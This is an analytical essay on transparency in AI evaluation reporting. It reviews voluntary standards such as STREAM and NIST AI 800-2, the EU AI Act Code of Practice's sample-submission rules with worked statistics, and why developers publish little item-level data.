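Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers report with what outsiders find. The team collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources from after release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. It scored each one on seven subjects:

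- bias
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

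Part of that gap comes from how the team chose its sources. It counted a developer's release report even if the report had nothing on bias, but it found third-party papers by searching for studies of each subject, and included only peer-reviewed ones. Papers found by searching for studies of bias can be expected to measure it. The decline over time is harder to attribute to the design, because it comes from comparing developers' reports with each other.

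The survey also shows that third parties can test a model for bias, but only the developer knows where the training data came from, how much training cost or how it treated the people who labelled the data. Similarly, outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but only the developer has the transcripts behind its own score.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published studies of bias in AI hiring tools. Only one of 21 common fairness measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time the studies reported results with no estimate of how much they might vary. These were academic papers, so commercial secrecy can't fully explain the missing error bars.

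The omission matters because people compare such results with a threshold, and an average alone doesn't show how often a tool falls below it. Under a common rule in employment law, a hiring process is suspect if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose a tool's ratio of selection rates follows a normal distribution across uses, with an average of 85%. The ratio falls below 80% about 5% of the time if the standard deviation is 3 points, and about 31% of the time if it is 10 points.

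### Voluntary standards and guidance

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and it comes with a three-page template. Its checklist works both as a guide for developers and as a scoring sheet for readers. Among other things, a report should give:

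- the number of items, their format and how they were scored
- one example item with a response
- the exact model version, and any safeguards that were active during the test
- the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- results under other test conditions
- for a model used as a grader, whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones
- what result would have shown the developer's conclusion to be wrong

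The comparison with human graders is especially useful to anyone who wants to combine evaluations, because it supplies the separate evidence about a grader's generosity that the joint likelihood needs. The requirement to describe the items helps readers avoid misleading comparisons. For example, OpenAI's report on o3 included a version of ProtocolQA, a public test of laboratory knowledge, that OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change may well have made the test better, but readers who missed it would compare o3 with models that only had to pick an option.

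STREAM covers the first two levels of release and a single item from the fourth. It does not cover item-level scores or the formula used to calculate uncertainty. That limit is sensible for questions about weapons. Developers may leave out sensitive details if they give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Item-level scores labelled with random codes would have been a small addition.

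NIST's AI 800-2 goes further, but it is a draft of voluntary practices for people who run benchmarks. NIST introduced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the international network's July guidance still cites the draft.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, a weaker category than an established one. It also covers statistical analysis and distinguishes variation between runs from variation between items. AI 800-3, which is about methods of analysis, covers explicit statistical models more fully.

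The Princeton researchers wanted the advice on transcripts to be stronger. They had used a language model to look for broken rules in full records of AI agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer service test. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, but the final accuracy scores did not show this. They argue that nobody can assess an agent's safety without its transcripts. They also asked NIST to recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task. This would show whether an agent fails unpredictably or always fails the same tasks, which a company could then route to people.

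The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government institutes, wrote its *Best Practice* guide for third-party evaluators. The guide treats summary scores as insufficient on their own and advises evaluators to keep full logs, with the code version and all the settings. It doesn't advise them to publish the logs, but keeping them makes it possible to release, share or re-grade the data later. The guide also asks for a standard error or interval with each result, but it gives little guidance on which statistical model to use because interpreting results is outside its scope.

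A companion post from ISED sets out what evaluators should disclose at a minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The list doesn't include item-level scores, although the post recommends being as open as possible by default. It warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage evaluators to game them. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems and took comments until mid-September.

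None of this guidance binds anyone.

### What European law adds

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document certain information, give it to the authorities or to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The article does not list publishing evaluation results among the duties for all providers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and issue fines.

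Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties, and the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

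The European Commission's (2025) text commits signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to serious risks and describe the tasks, scoring, settings and any human comparison. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Signatories can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. By contrast, METR's reviews depend on what a developer agrees to show.

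Five samples are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If a fraction f of the responses is faulty, the chance that five random samples include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^5.$$

If 30% of responses were faulty, roughly the share of invalid items that reviewers found in GSM8K, five samples would include at least one faulty response 83% of the time. If the grader mishandled only 5% of responses, five samples would include at least one of them 23% of the time, and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore the most important part of this rule.

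Random samples are also of little use for comparing models. If two developers each submit five random items from the same 200-item test, there is only a 12% chance that the two sets share an item. To compare the models question by question, the AI Office would have to ask both developers for the same items.

The Code comes close to the fifth level of release in its glossary. It requires evaluations to be rigorous, which includes being reproducible, and one way developers can show this is to release adequate amounts of evaluation data and code securely to the AI Office. To show that results are accurate, they can, for example, test for statistical significance and use large enough samples. Developers could also meet the standard by other means, and the Code does not ask for a written statistical model.

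The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary needs to give only a high-level description of the results. Everything else stays with the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules.

| Instrument | Status | Item-level data | Statistical model |
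|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary, for public reports | One example item and response | Uncertainty only |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Evaluators should consider reporting item-level results | Statistical analysis, with uncertainty |
| NAAIMES guide | Advice to third-party evaluators | Evaluators keep full logs | Uncertainty only |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | At least five random samples per evaluation, more on request | Not requested, though code may help to show reproducibility |
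| EU Code, public summary | Same, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | None | None |

It is still unclear how much the AI Office will use its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some went to developers of advanced models, which the Commission has not named, and covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. If that many companies failed to publish something the law requires, voluntary advice to release item-level data will probably have little effect on its own. Reading thousands of transcripts also takes staff as well as legal powers, and the chairs who drafted the chapter had recommended that the Commission increase the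 AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### Why developers publish so little

In interviews for Reuel and colleagues' social impact study, developers said they gave disclosure low priority unless it helped people adopt the model or the law required it. Item-level data do little to increase adoption because most buyers read only the score.

Developers are also short of time in the weeks before a launch. If a fault spoils three of ten planned runs, a team may report fewer runs instead of starting again. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common template would help because nobody would have to decide under pressure what to include. A template could improve the reporting of settings and runs, which take little effort to write down, but it wouldn't make a company more willing to show its results in detail.

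Developers also benefit from unclear methods. A company that chooses its own setup can usually find one that makes its model look good, and a competitor that discloses more gives critics more material. McCaslin and colleagues describe selective practices such as testing several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark and comparing a new model with competitors' out-of-date scores.

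One proposal is for independent organisations to run the headline evaluations. A company would give the evaluator access to a model at least a week before launch and choose which tests to run, and the evaluator would commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company wanted its own tools or harness, the evaluator would run the tests both ways and report both scores. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost so that no single funder had control, and companies would have no seats on the evaluator's board. In the meantime, developers could agree on one method for each public benchmark and rerun their older models with it.

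The model for this is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Taking part is voluntary. Manufacturers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Manufacturers now take part because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times, but it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. AI developers often fail to do this with their own results.

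The comparison is encouraging but has limits. A car on sale is the same as the one that was crash-tested, whereas a developer can change a model between the test and the launch, and it is difficult to check that it hasn't. An evaluator that uses private questions may have to send them to the developer's servers, the problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. A single evaluator's harness and grader would also affect every score in the same way, which hardly matters when people compare models but does matter when a regulator compares a score with a fixed danger threshold. The proposal favours separate evaluators for subjects such as programming and biology, which would bring in expertise, but each score would still come from only one evaluator.

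Independent testing would make scores easier to compare, but it would not necessarily make item-level results public. NIST's AITE programme has no plans to publish them. Any agreement with an outside evaluator would therefore need to include item-level release from the start.

Companies have little reason to release detailed evaluation data voluntarily while they all benefit from vague reporting. That could change if one developer committed to releasing it and advertised the fact, because its competitors would have to explain why they hadn't. Governments and companies that buy AI services could also push for it by refusing to sign large contracts without an independent evaluation and by asking for the item-level scores. Many of them already run their own tests before buying, so this might even save them money.
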